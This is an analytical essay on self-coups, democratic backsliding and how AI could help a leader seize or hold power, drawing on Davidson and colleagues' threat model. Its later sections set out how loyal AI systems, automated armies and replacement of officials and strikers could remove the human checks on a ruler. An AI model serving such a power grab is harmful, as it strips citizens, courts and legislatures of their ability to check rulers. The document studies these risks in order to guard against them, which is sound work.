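Fujimori announced on the night of 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress, where his party held few seats, and suspending the constitution. Troops surrounded Congress and the main courthouse. He needed the support of the military commanders and already had it before the announcement, because they were fighting the Shining Path guerrillas and thought Congress was hindering them. Polls taken soon afterward put public support at around 80%. Members of the closed Congress swore in a vice president as the lawful head of state, but no one who commanded troops obeyed him. Under foreign pressure, Fujimori held elections for a new Congress, which his supporters won. He governed until 2000, when, as Zhu recounts, his regime collapsed amid scandals and he fled to Japan.

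Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, tried the same thing on 25 May 1993. He declared Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court dissolved, and the army command went along at first. But Serrano needed the electoral tribunal to organise a vote for a new assembly, and its members refused. The judges of the Constitutional Court met anyway and ruled his decree void. Newspapers defied his censors, business leaders and unions turned against him, and the United States moved to cut off aid. Within a week the army had decided to support the court's ruling, and Serrano was removed from office. Congress replaced him with the human rights ombudsman, who had escaped arrest on the first day.

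Peru's Pedro Castillo had even less support when he tried to close Congress on 7 December 2022, hours before it was due to vote on his impeachment. His ministers began to resign almost immediately. The armed forces and the police refused in a joint statement to back him, and Congress met early and removed him with 101 of its 130 votes. His own police escort arrested him on the way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison.

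Judges and legislators have no troops, but their decisions can change what soldiers expect of one another. In Guatemala, the court's ruling gave the army a lawful reason to abandon Serrano. Because every officer knew the others had also heard the ruling, it was risky for any one commander to stay with him. In Peru, Fujimori's opponents also had the law on their side, but by the time they acted, the commanders had already publicly backed him.

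### Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that he had a network of loyalists in place in key commands beforehand and that elite units were sent to occupy important institutions.

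Yoon had not prepared his party. Chin and Wright call it very unusual for a leader to attempt a self-coup with no apparent backing from his own party's leaders. Legislators climbed fences and pushed past soldiers to reach the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law.

The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he did not carry out the order. Troops were also reluctant to attack the crowds that had gathered outside, according to a commentary published by ArcaMax. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) attributes Yoon's failure mainly to the legislature, which met before the army could stop it. Similarly, in Washington on 6 January 2021, Congress refused to overturn the election and the military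 played no part. But in Seoul, legislators reached the chamber partly because soldiers hesitated, so the roles of the legislature and the army can't be fully separated.

Yoon's cabinet did not stop him. He called eleven members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several testified that he simply told them what he had decided (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He told nine others too late or not at all. A president can ignore advisers he appoints and can dismiss, but not a legislature with the legal power to cancel his decree.

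The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In between, he used his presidential guards to block investigators who came to arrest him. When the investigators returned in mid-January, most of the guards stood aside, which machines that obeyed only Yoon would not have done.

A court sentenced Yoon Suk Yeol to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading a rebellion. He has appealed, and prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. A separate seven-year sentence, for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest, became final in July 2026. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone operations against North Korea.

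The case of Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, shows how hard it can be to judge the people around a leader. A trial court sentenced Han to 23 years for helping Yoon, and an appeal court reduced this to 15. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court overturned part of the conviction in November 2026 by nine votes to three. Prosecutors said Han had proposed a cabinet meeting to make martial law look lawful. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority found that prosecutors hadn't proved this intent, and that the meeting was little more than a formality that could not have restrained Yoon. The judges upheld other findings, including that Han had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media outlets. He remains in custody while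 a lower court rehears the case.

### Venezuela

In *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy*, Lee treats South Korea as an exception to the gradual decline that most troubled democracies now experience. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's *Backsliding* (2021) describes how this decline happened in sixteen countries. Polarisation weakens the political centre and persuades voters that the other side is dangerous, which helps a leader with autocratic leanings to win office and keep his supporters afterward. If his party also wins the legislature, legislators pass his laws instead of checking his power. He then weakens democracy in small steps, each of which is too minor or too technical to provoke mass resistance and makes the next one easier. Because Haggard and Kaufman chose countries where democracy had declined, their cases can't show how often polarised countries avoid that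 outcome.

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998, after an economic decline that had discredited the two main parties. The opposition still held Congress, so he bypassed it through a constituent assembly, which voters approved. His allies won more than 90% of the assembly's seats with little more than half the votes, under rules his government had drawn up. The new constitution of 1999 gave presidents longer terms and allowed immediate re-election.

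Opponents deposed Chávez for two days in April 2002, and then tried to force him out with a strike at the state oil company. He dismissed about 18,000 of its employees. In 2004 his majority in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. That year, a legislator published the names of millions of people who had signed petitions for a recall vote against Chávez, and officials used the list to deny people jobs and services. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found that signers' earnings fell by about 5% after the list came out.

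The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, so Chávez's allies won every seat. Voters narrowly refused to abolish term limits in 2007 but agreed in 2009. By then Chávez rarely needed to break the law, since he could change it or have loyal judges reinterpret it.

His successor, Nicolás Maduro, relied much more on open force. When the opposition won two thirds of the legislature in 2015, the outgoing majority appointed more Supreme Court judges. The court suspended enough opposition members to break the two-thirds majority and then annulled the legislature's laws. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results, while the opposition published tally sheets from most polling places that showed he had lost heavily. The army stayed with him. American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice president took over.

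Davidson called Venezuela the best case of an executive coup from start to finish, and told Filan that opponents had at one point jailed its head of state, who then got out and won re-election. In fact, Chávez spent two years in prison before he ever held office, for his own attempted military coup in 1992. The correction matters a little, because a country where officers had tried to seize power twice that year was not a typical mature democracy.

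### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in 2010. Hungary has one legislative chamber, and two thirds of its members can change the constitution, so Orbán could change it without votes from other parties.

Fidesz first changed the rules for choosing constitutional judges so that it could pick them without other parties, and then enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15. It passed a new constitution in 2011 without opposition votes. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out a large share of Hungary's senior judges at once. The EU's top court ruled against this in 2012, but by then others had filled many of their posts. Fidesz nominees held every seat on a new media regulator, and businessmen friendly to the party bought newspapers and broadcasters. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them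 to a single pro-government foundation.

Fidesz also redrew the electoral districts and changed how votes were converted into seats. In 2014 it won only about 45% of the vote but exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority. It lost that majority in a by-election a few months later and regained it in 2018. Orbán did not need to send soldiers to parliament, because legislators, party officials, judges and businessmen cooperated with him willingly, many of them for money or promotion.

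Orbán lost the April 2026 election and conceded the same night. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider until 2024, won a little over half the vote. Rules that Fidesz had written to favour the largest party helped Tisza turn that into more than two thirds of the seats. Orbán's appointees still held many long-term posts, but Magyar had the votes to amend the constitution.

In 2025, Davidson cited Hungary as a recent example of a country becoming autocratic. Orbán had done real damage to its democracy over fifteen years, but he had never removed the last check on his power, an election in which the votes would be counted and the loser would leave office. Maduro had removed that check in Venezuela, with the help of willing judges, election officials and soldiers.

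### Why voters may not stop it

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how much voters care about undemocratic positions in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of invented candidates, with randomly varied parties, policies and personal details, and asked which they would vote for. Some candidates also supported something undemocratic, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party.

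On average, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12% of their votes. Much of that loss came from people who had no strong reason to prefer them. When the two candidates came from different parties and disagreed about policy as real candidates do, only about 3.5% of voters abandoned their favourite for being undemocratic. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly.

A voter in this situation compares two things. Let *v* be how much better he likes his own candidate's party and policies, and *h* how much he dislikes the undemocratic position. He switches only if

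*h* > *v*

Polarisation raises *v*, so a voter can value democracy as much as ever and still stop defending it. If 3.5% of a leader's supporters switch to his rival, a leader with more than about 51.8% of the vote still wins. A party like Fidesz, which could keep a large majority of seats with 45% of the vote, is at even less risk of losing power this way.

The experiment used hypothetical candidates and presented each violation as fact. Real leaders deny their violations or call them reform, which probably makes voters even less likely to punish them. But voters can also remove a leader for other reasons. Magyar campaigned largely on corruption, living costs and public services, and his victory restored a check on power, though few voters may have had that in mind.

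### Whether backsliding is overstated

The most widely used figures come from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate their countries. In its 2026 report, V-Dem found more than forty countries moving toward autocracy and fewer than twenty moving toward democracy. Nearly three quarters of the world's people live in countries it classifies as autocracies. For the first time in more than fifty years, it did not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, its highest category.

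Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this picture in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at measures that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders escape term limits and how many journalists are in prison, and found little or no global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have given lower marks for the same behaviour because they had become stricter, or more pessimistic after years of news about democratic decline.

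Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that they found no sign of such a shift among their experts. They also argued that objective measures miss the kind of erosion at issue. Hungary held regular elections throughout Orbán's rule, and a count of imprisoned journalists would not reveal that his friends had bought the press.

Both sides accept that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but they disagree about whether the world as a whole has become less democratic. Davidson's argument requires only that elected leaders sometimes succeed in removing the checks on their power. If Little and Meng are right, however, such leaders are less common than headlines suggest, and elections still remove ruling parties about as often as before.

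### What AI would add

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a leader who is already in office, none of which requires robot soldiers.

The first is political strategy. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to win elections by large margins, spread targeted disinformation, choose allies, and find legal loopholes that let him weaken checks on his power while denying it. In the interview with Filan, Davidson said he expected persuasion to improve earlier than planning, because models learn from vast numbers of conversations but get little feedback on how political plans turn out. His main evidence was a covert experiment on Reddit, in which AI-written comments persuaded people far better than most human ones. He was recalling the experiment from memory, and Filan doubted that the researchers would publish it.

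A small electoral advantage can have large effects. Fidesz, for example, would have lost its two-thirds majority in 2014 with one seat fewer. But AI gives a leader such an advantage only if his opponents have much worse AI. A president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI would first have to take control of AI development from the companies that do it. Davidson thought it unclear whether exclusive access would be enough, and expected a leader to use it mainly to put AI systems loyal to him into government and the army.

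The second is cheap labour for selective enforcement. Governments leave many laws partly unenforced because they lack the staff, and a leader with AI workers could enforce them against his opponents alone. Suppose an opposition party has 200,000 activists and donors, and one in five has broken some minor rule. Investigators who can examine 2,000 people a year will find about 400 offenders a year, while AI systems that examine everyone will find 40,000. If the courts can hear only 5,000 extra cases a year, they will need eight years to try them all. A leader can avoid the courts by using penalties that need no trial, such as taking away contracts, licences or jobs. Venezuelan officials did this in 2004 using only a list of names.

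Davidson and colleagues want a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. Each prosecution in this example might be lawful, so the rule would have to apply to the pattern of prosecutions. An AI system can at least keep a complete record of whom it examined and why. A court or legislature with access to the records could check whether supporters who had broken the same rules were treated the same way.

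The third is replacing officials with AI. Civil servants can delay an order, interpret it narrowly, refuse it or tell the press. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would remove these checks, and he would no longer need an ideology that made his orders acceptable to thousands of people. Chávez dismissed 18,000 oil workers, which badly damaged the industry. With capable AI, he might have done it sooner and with less damage.

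All three mainly affect people who carry out decisions. Many of those who stopped self-coups were people with the legal authority to make them.

| Who refused | What AI could do for the leader | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala's constitutional judges, 1993 | Find legal arguments that might win some of them over | Only the judges could rule |
| Guatemala's electoral tribunal, 1993 | Replace the staff who run elections | Its members would still decide whether to call one |
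| Castillo's ministers, 2022 | Keep the ministries working after they resigned | Congress could still remove him |
| South Korea's legislators, 2024 | Guard the chamber with machines that don't hesitate | They might still meet elsewhere and vote |
| South Korea's commanders and presidential guards, 2024–25 | Replace them | Nothing, unless the machines also obeyed the courts or the legislature |

Replacing a judge's clerks with AI doesn't give a president control over the judge's vote. But the president's opponents can't simply use their own AI to undo what he has done, because, as Davidson pointed out to Filan, whoever holds formal authority decides which software runs a ministry or an army, and outsiders can only offer analysis.

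A leader can also change who holds the authority, as Orbán did by choosing new judges and Chávez did by enlarging the court. Both had legislative majorities. A leader with such a majority already has most of what he needs to erode democracy gradually, though AI might make the process faster and more thorough. A leader without one, like Yoon or Castillo, would need AI to win the votes or to ignore the legislature.

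A leader needs force to ignore the legislature, so the most dangerous version of the argument again involves robots. In a scenario Davidson described to Filan, tension with China leads the United States to automate its army in a hurry, and the president insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, who has always controlled the country's weapons. Opponents object, but he is politically strong enough to get his way. Without having to shoot anyone, he uses the robots to send protesters home, ignores one court ruling after another, and fires or jails officials who resist. The plan is obvious enough that he doesn't need an AI adviser to devise a brilliant strategy.

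Davidson thought such an army would violate the clear intention of the American constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text forbids it. Filan added that at some point the people who resisted would look like the ones staging a coup. The president therefore has an advantage over a general or a company executive at every stage until he defies a court or legislature. If he already controls the machines by then, it may be impossible to make him comply.

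The historical record supports Davidson's ranking up to a point. Elected leaders have attempted self-coups in countries where a military coup was hardly imaginable, and Chin and Wright find that self-coups have overtaken military coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the Soviet Union fell. But their high success rate comes mostly from weaker democracies. The American and South Korean attempts failed, and Orbán, who used legal means and went further than either, left office when he lost an election. In each case, people outside the leader's control made a decision and enough of the armed forces and police accepted it. An automated force that obeyed only the leader would remove the protection that comes from armed people accepting such decisions. A legislature could prevent this by requiring, before the army buys the machines, that they stop when a court or the legislature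 orders them to.

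## Whether a new ruler can govern without people

Once the army stops opposing a usurper, he still has to run the country. He needs power-station crews, tax officials and police officers to turn up for work, and foreign banks and governments to keep dealing with him. Most new rulers get this cooperation fairly easily, because people need their wages and fear arrest. But some have lost power because they didn't get it. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this danger for a usurper by replacing anyone who refuses to cooperate.

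### A dictator's two problems

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik argues that every dictator has two problems: keeping the population from rising against him (*authoritarian control*) and governing with allies who could overthrow him (*authoritarian power-sharing*). Allies have been the greater danger. Of the 303 dictators Svolik counted who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed 205, while popular uprisings or public pressure for democracy brought down 62.

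Sharing power is hard because no court can enforce the promises a dictator and his allies make to one another. The allies' main protection is their ability to overthrow him if he cheats them. Using soldiers to control the population can make sharing power even harder, because it gives the soldiers bargaining power. Machines that reliably obeyed the dictator could help with both problems, since he could use them to police the streets without giving them a share of power.

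### The price of loyalty

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which treats loyalty as something a ruler buys. The selectorate is everyone who could have a say in who rules, such as all the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. The ruler stays in power as long as no rival can offer the coalition's members a better deal.

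A member who deserts the ruler takes a risk, because a victorious rival may later choose a different coalition. A simplified version of the theory shows what this does to the price of loyalty. Let *R* be the state's yearly revenue, *S* the size of the selectorate, *W* the size of the winning coalition and *x* what the ruler pays each member a year. Members expect ten more years in politics. A rival offers them the entire revenue in his first year, but each has only a *W*/*S* chance of keeping his place for the other nine. The ruler keeps their loyalty if he pays enough that

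10*x* = *R*/*W* + 9(*W*/*S*)*x*

With revenue of $1 billion and a selectorate of 100,000 people, the yearly cost is as follows.

| People in the winning coalition | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $3,600 | $182 million |
| 10,000 | $11,000 | $110 million |
| 1,000 | $101,000 | $101 million |
| 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

A ruler who cuts his coalition from 50,000 people to 10,000 saves $72 million a year, but cutting it from 1,000 to 100 saves him almost nothing, because a rival can still offer the whole treasury and has fewer people to divide it among. He can stop paying a coalition only if he needs nobody to help him rule.

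AI might also shrink the selectorate. Suppose machines do nearly everything, and only 200 people in the country know how to maintain and control them. If the ruler needs 100 of these people, each has an even chance of keeping his place under a rival, so the amount the ruler must pay him rises to $1.8 million. A ruler who has automated most of the state could therefore have to pay his few remaining helpers unusually well, unless he trains many more than he needs.

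The theory also predicts how a ruler treats everyone else. A ruler with a large coalition can pay each member only a little, so he does better by spending on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools. A ruler with a small coalition has less reason to do so. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) challenged the statistical evidence for the theory, finding that many of its main results disappeared once they properly controlled for how democratic each country was. The claim that coalition size determines how well a government treats its people depends on those results, though the arithmetic of buying loyalty doesn't.

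### Berlin in 1920

In early 1920, the German government ordered a naval brigade to disband because the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to reduce its forces. On 13 March the brigade marched into Berlin instead, backed by General Walther von Lüttwitz. Most army leaders refused to defend the government, which fled the city. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

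Trade unions and the Social Democratic ministers called a general strike, which about 12 million people joined. Berlin lost most of its electricity, gas, water and public transport. Germany already had a volunteer corps, the Technische Nothilfe, that ran essential plants during strikes, but it could not make up for a walkout on this scale. Senior ministry officials refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money without a valid signature. He reportedly told the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, to take the money by force, and Ehrhardt answered that he was an officer, not a bank robber. Kapp resigned on 17 March and fled to Sweden.

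Historians disagree about how much the strike contributed to Kapp's defeat. Many army commanders had never joined him and were waiting to see who would win, and by the fourth day some of the security forces in Berlin wanted him gone. Officials and officers in parts of eastern Germany did recognise him. The strike and other officials' refusal to cooperate probably mattered partly because they showed the waiting commanders that he couldn't govern.

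AI systems that obeyed Kapp could have drafted his decrees and run the ministries. It would have been much harder to provide machines that could replace the strikers in the power stations and waterworks. The central bank had plenty of clerks who could pay Kapp, but it refused because it had no lawful order to do so. Whether an automated payment system would have paid him would have depended on whose authorisation it accepted and whether anyone loyal to him could change that.

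### Ghana under Acheampong

In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave Ghana as an example of the old constraint on military rulers. He told Filan that dissatisfaction after a coup there was so widespread that the soldiers ended up handing power to a more democratic government. He named no year or leader, but the best match is 1972 to 1979. Soldiers also returned power to civilians in 1969, but that junta had planned to do so. The junta that took over in 1972 had no such plan, according to GhanaWeb's *The National Redemption Council Years, 1972-79*.

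Colonel Ignatius Acheampong seized power in January 1972 and was popular at first. He raised the value of the currency and refused to pay $90 million in debts to British companies. In 1975 he restricted the ruling council to a few senior officers. He put officers in charge of every ministry and state enterprise, and gave junior officers and sergeants posts in local government. The council thought the country's problems came from poor organisation and that military methods would fix them.

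Replacing civilian managers with soldiers did not fix the economy. Higher oil prices and a lack of foreign currency left the country short of fuel. The state paid cocoa farmers so little that some smuggled their crop into Togo or Côte d'Ivoire. By 1978 cocoa production had fallen to half its 1964 peak, and inflation may have reached 300%.

Students and lawyers led the opposition, and Kawa's *The third Ghana coup, 1978* also names university teachers, nurses and doctors. They wanted a return to civilian rule, but Acheampong proposed a "union government" of soldiers and civilians without political parties. When professional groups went on strike in mid-1977, he promised to hand over power within two years, and in March 1978 he held a referendum on union government. Opponents faced physical intimidation and could expect little help from the police, according to EAUMF's *April 3, 1978*. The electoral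 commissioner, Isaac Abban, went into hiding during the count. Acheampong claimed victory, banned several organisations and jailed as many as 300 opponents.

Acheampong's fellow officers forced him out in July 1978. The new ruler, General Fred Akuffo, promised elections and legalised political parties, but strikes continued. In June 1979, two weeks before the vote, junior officers overthrew him. They executed Akuffo, Acheampong and another former military ruler, but the elections went ahead, as GlobalSecurity's page *1978* recounts. Ninsin, in *Ghana*, dates the civilian government from 24 September 1979 to 31 December 1981, when Jerry Rawlings overthrew it.

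Davidson is right that professional groups and strikers made the country harder to govern and that soldiers eventually gave up power. But his summary leaves out two changes of military ruler, several executions and how briefly democracy lasted. Acheampong governed for more than six years before other officers removed him. Civilian refusal worked largely by giving his allies a reason to remove him, so in this case Svolik's two problems were closely connected.

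Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could have replaced the groups that would not cooperate. AI doctors and administrators might have kept the hospitals open during a strike. But Ghana's hospitals also lacked drugs, and its vehicles lacked spare parts, because the government was short of foreign currency, which it would also have needed to import robots.

### How often civil resistance works

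In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people can join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied crowd has more ties to the officials, business owners and soldiers who keep a ruler in power.

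Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides, but such defections occurred in only about half of the successful campaigns. If AI had prevented only these defections, many campaigns might still have won through strikes, pressure from business or foreign governments, or divisions among the ruler's allies. The success rates may exaggerate how well nonviolent methods work, because large peaceful movements tend to form where a government is already weak, and small ones that the police quickly suppress may be missing from the data.

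In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence had succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34% of the time since 2010. Violent campaigns had succeeded only 8% of the time since 2010. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign had also fallen, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too much on street protests and too little on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Governments have also become better at dividing and discrediting their opponents.

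Belarus shows how a ruler can survive a mass refusal to cooperate, even without advanced AI. After President Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in August 2020, more than 100,000 people marched in Minsk on several Sundays, and workers walked out of some of the country's biggest state factories. Managers threatened to fire the strikers, the police arrested their leaders, and most of the strikes faded within weeks. When journalists and technicians left state television, Lukashenko brought in Russians to replace them. Vladimir Putin lent him money and said that a Russian police force was ready to intervene. The Belarusian security forces remained almost entirely loyal.

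Lukashenko had to replace only a few workers because most strikers returned. AI would give a ruler in his position many more replacements, but rulers who keep their police and one strong foreign ally already defeat most strikes. Automating all work would therefore weaken resistance campaigns less than the success rates of the 1990s suggest, though it could defeat campaigns that would otherwise win.

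### Oil revenue and AI revenue

A ruler also needs people because they pay taxes. Scholars have long suspected that oil money makes governments less accountable by freeing them from this need. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested this idea with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even at similar income levels. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and oil wealth doesn't bring the changes in education and work that often accompany economic growth.

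But comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in far more than oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil and mineral income grew, and in some tests countries became slightly more democratic.

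Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once governments nationalised their oil industries and collected the money themselves, oil did seem to help autocrats stay in power. The period since then is short, and the two sides still disagree about how to interpret it. But if Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of a resource depends on who receives the profits.

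Several writers apply the argument to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served their citizens partly because states needed citizens' work and taxes, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to keep citizens represented. They think competition alone could make people unnecessary to companies and governments, even if no one tries to seize power.

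*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes a similar comparison but says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of those two countries have relatively high incomes, and the state has used oil money to pay for jobs, fuel and health care. The Gulf monarchies show that people whose taxes a ruler doesn't need can live comfortably and still have little say in how he governs. A ruler who depended on AI revenue might likewise find it cheaper to keep people content than to repress them.

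AI revenue, like oil revenue, would come from a few large producers that employ few people, but it could be much larger. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and think a similar share might eventually go to AI. Oil revenue frees a government from taxing its workers, but the government still needs people to drive lorries and staff hospitals. AI could do this work as well as provide revenue, so it might reduce a ruler's dependence on people more than oil does.

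Some differences between AI and oil might also protect citizens. An oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor, but many AI companies would sell mostly to businesses and households at home. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy. If people lost their wages, those sales would shrink unless the government gave people money or AI companies found other customers. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can also move some of its computing and profits abroad, so a ruler might come to depend on the company's executives instead of on taxpayers.

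Governments are still far from relying on AI for their revenue. Personal income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue. A usurper who took over before this changed would still depend on taxing people's earnings, and a long strike would quickly cut his government's revenue.

### Outlasting a strike

Davidson and colleagues accept that full automation won't happen overnight. A ruler could therefore seize power years before being able to govern without people, since a seizure might take only the automated units near the capital or the hacking of a few important systems. Desk work may also become easy to automate well before physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, predicts that AI will speed up research that relies on reasoning or simulation more than research that needs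 slow or expensive experiments. A new ruler might then have an obedient, automated tax office but still depend on people to repair water pipes.

Partial automation would help a new ruler mainly by giving him time, so he could break a strike long before he could do without workers. Suppose 2% of a power grid's equipment breaks down each week, and the grid fails once 10% is out of order. If people do all the repairs and go on strike, the grid fails after five weeks. If machines do 60% of the repairs, it lasts about twelve weeks, and if they do 90%, almost a year. Strikers whose savings last eight weeks would win if people did all the repairs but lose if machines did 60%, even though the ruler would still need people for the other 40%.

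A ruler needs several services at once. If electricity, food and fuel supply, repair, and policing each had an 80% chance of lasting through a strike, independently of the others, all four would last only about 41% of the time. In practice, they would tend to fail together, because fuel pumps need electricity and power stations need fuel. A strike in one service that still depended on people could therefore stop many automated ones.

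As the human workforce shrinks, each remaining worker becomes more important but easier to single out. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Few workers were harder to replace at short notice, but supervisors, military controllers and non-striking colleagues kept a reduced service running, and the strike failed. A few hundred engineers could coordinate a walkout more easily than 12 million Germans could, but a ruler could also bribe or guard a few hundred people.

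People who expected machines to replace them would have good reason to go on strike as soon as possible. A ruler would therefore want them to believe he had no such plans, and he might not need to replace most of them anyway. Davidson told Filan that a president with a robot army would probably avoid unnecessary force, since he would benefit from continued public support. Davidson also suggested, without having thought it through, that a dictator might leave markets running and put AI systems loyal to him only at the important decision points. This would require much less automation, but the ruler would still depend on millions of people doing their jobs.

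*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make authoritarian rule less secure, because AI agents can act against a regime but can't share the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice that strong states try to inspire, and because automation will leave such states with many redundant and disaffected citizens. The first problem could bring down a ruler who has no human forces to fall back on. The second is less clearly a danger. People without jobs may be angrier and have more time to protest, but they can't go on strike, and a ruler with machines for police wouldn't have to worry about the police sympathizing with the crowd.

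### Allies who can see what is coming

Dictators have always been able to discard close allies, but they have had to replace them with other people. Davidson and colleagues think that AI would make those human replacements unnecessary. An ally who understood this would know that his share of power would last only until AI could replace him.

Suppose an official earns 50 a year under the lawful government and expects to work for another twenty years, so his career is worth 1,000 to him. A usurper offers him 150 a year. That would total 3,000 over twenty years, but only 600 if machines replace him after four. He should refuse unless the usurper pays him at least 400 in advance, and even then the usurper might take it back. A promise to keep him on is worth little, because he can't punish the usurper for breaking it once the machines are ready.

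Potential allies who expect the new ruler to stop needing them could therefore be harder to recruit for the seizure. They might ask for lasting control over part of the automated force, which would preserve some sharing of power, or remove the new ruler while they still could. This protection is weaker if each official expects to be one of the few the ruler keeps, or fears that someone else will take the offer if he refuses. It doesn't apply if the usurper needs no allies for the seizure, and it depends on officials believing that the machines will soon work, which many might doubt.

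### Foreign governments

A ruler who automated his country's workforce would still depend on other countries. He may need imported fuel, food, spare parts and loans, and foreign governments can freeze his assets or, as France did in Gabon, send troops against him. AI would add to his imports, since most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. An embargo wouldn't stop the chips he already had from working, but he would find it hard to replace them or build more robots and data centres.

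A country without its own leading AI developer would also depend on foreign suppliers for its AI systems. Filan suggested that developers could refuse to sell AI weapons to governments that seemed likely to misuse them. Davidson thought this would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. One friendly government can be enough to keep a ruler in power when others cut him off, as Russia's help for Lukashenko showed.

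Davidson and colleagues think that outsiders could stop the ruler of a single state from keeping power indefinitely. They are more worried about a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States. Its new ruler might dominate other countries by preventing them from developing powerful AI, inventing new kinds of weapons or making his economy grow much faster than theirs. But until then he would need Taiwanese chips and foreign customers, probably in the same years that he still needed his own repair crews.

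## Why coups are rare in wealthy democracies, and what that shows about AI

Davidson and colleagues worry most about an overthrow of the United States government, but successful coups are almost unknown in rich democracies. Anyone who thinks AI could change that has to explain why decades of experience are a poor guide. The explanation depends on what has protected these democracies and how much of that protection relied on soldiers.

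### Where coups happen

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, counts 491 coup attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and early September 2023, using that month's version of Powell and Thyne's dataset. About half of the attempts succeeded. Four fifths of the countries had more than one attempt, with 23 in Bolivia and 20 in Argentina.

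VOA's *Coups in Africa* gives the regional totals to October 2023, by which time there had been one more.

| Region | Attempts since 1950 | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 220 | 109 |
| Latin America | 146 | 70 |
| East Asia | 49 | 27 |
| Middle East | 44 | 21 |
| Europe | 17 | 8 |
| South Asia | 16 | 10 |

The world averaged about twelve coup attempts a year in the 1960s and three a year in the 2010s. There were fifteen between 2020 and September 2023, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa. Africa had about 40 attempts a decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, then 22 in the 2000s and 17 in the 2010s. The share that succeeded rose from 36% in the 2000s to 64% in 2020–23.

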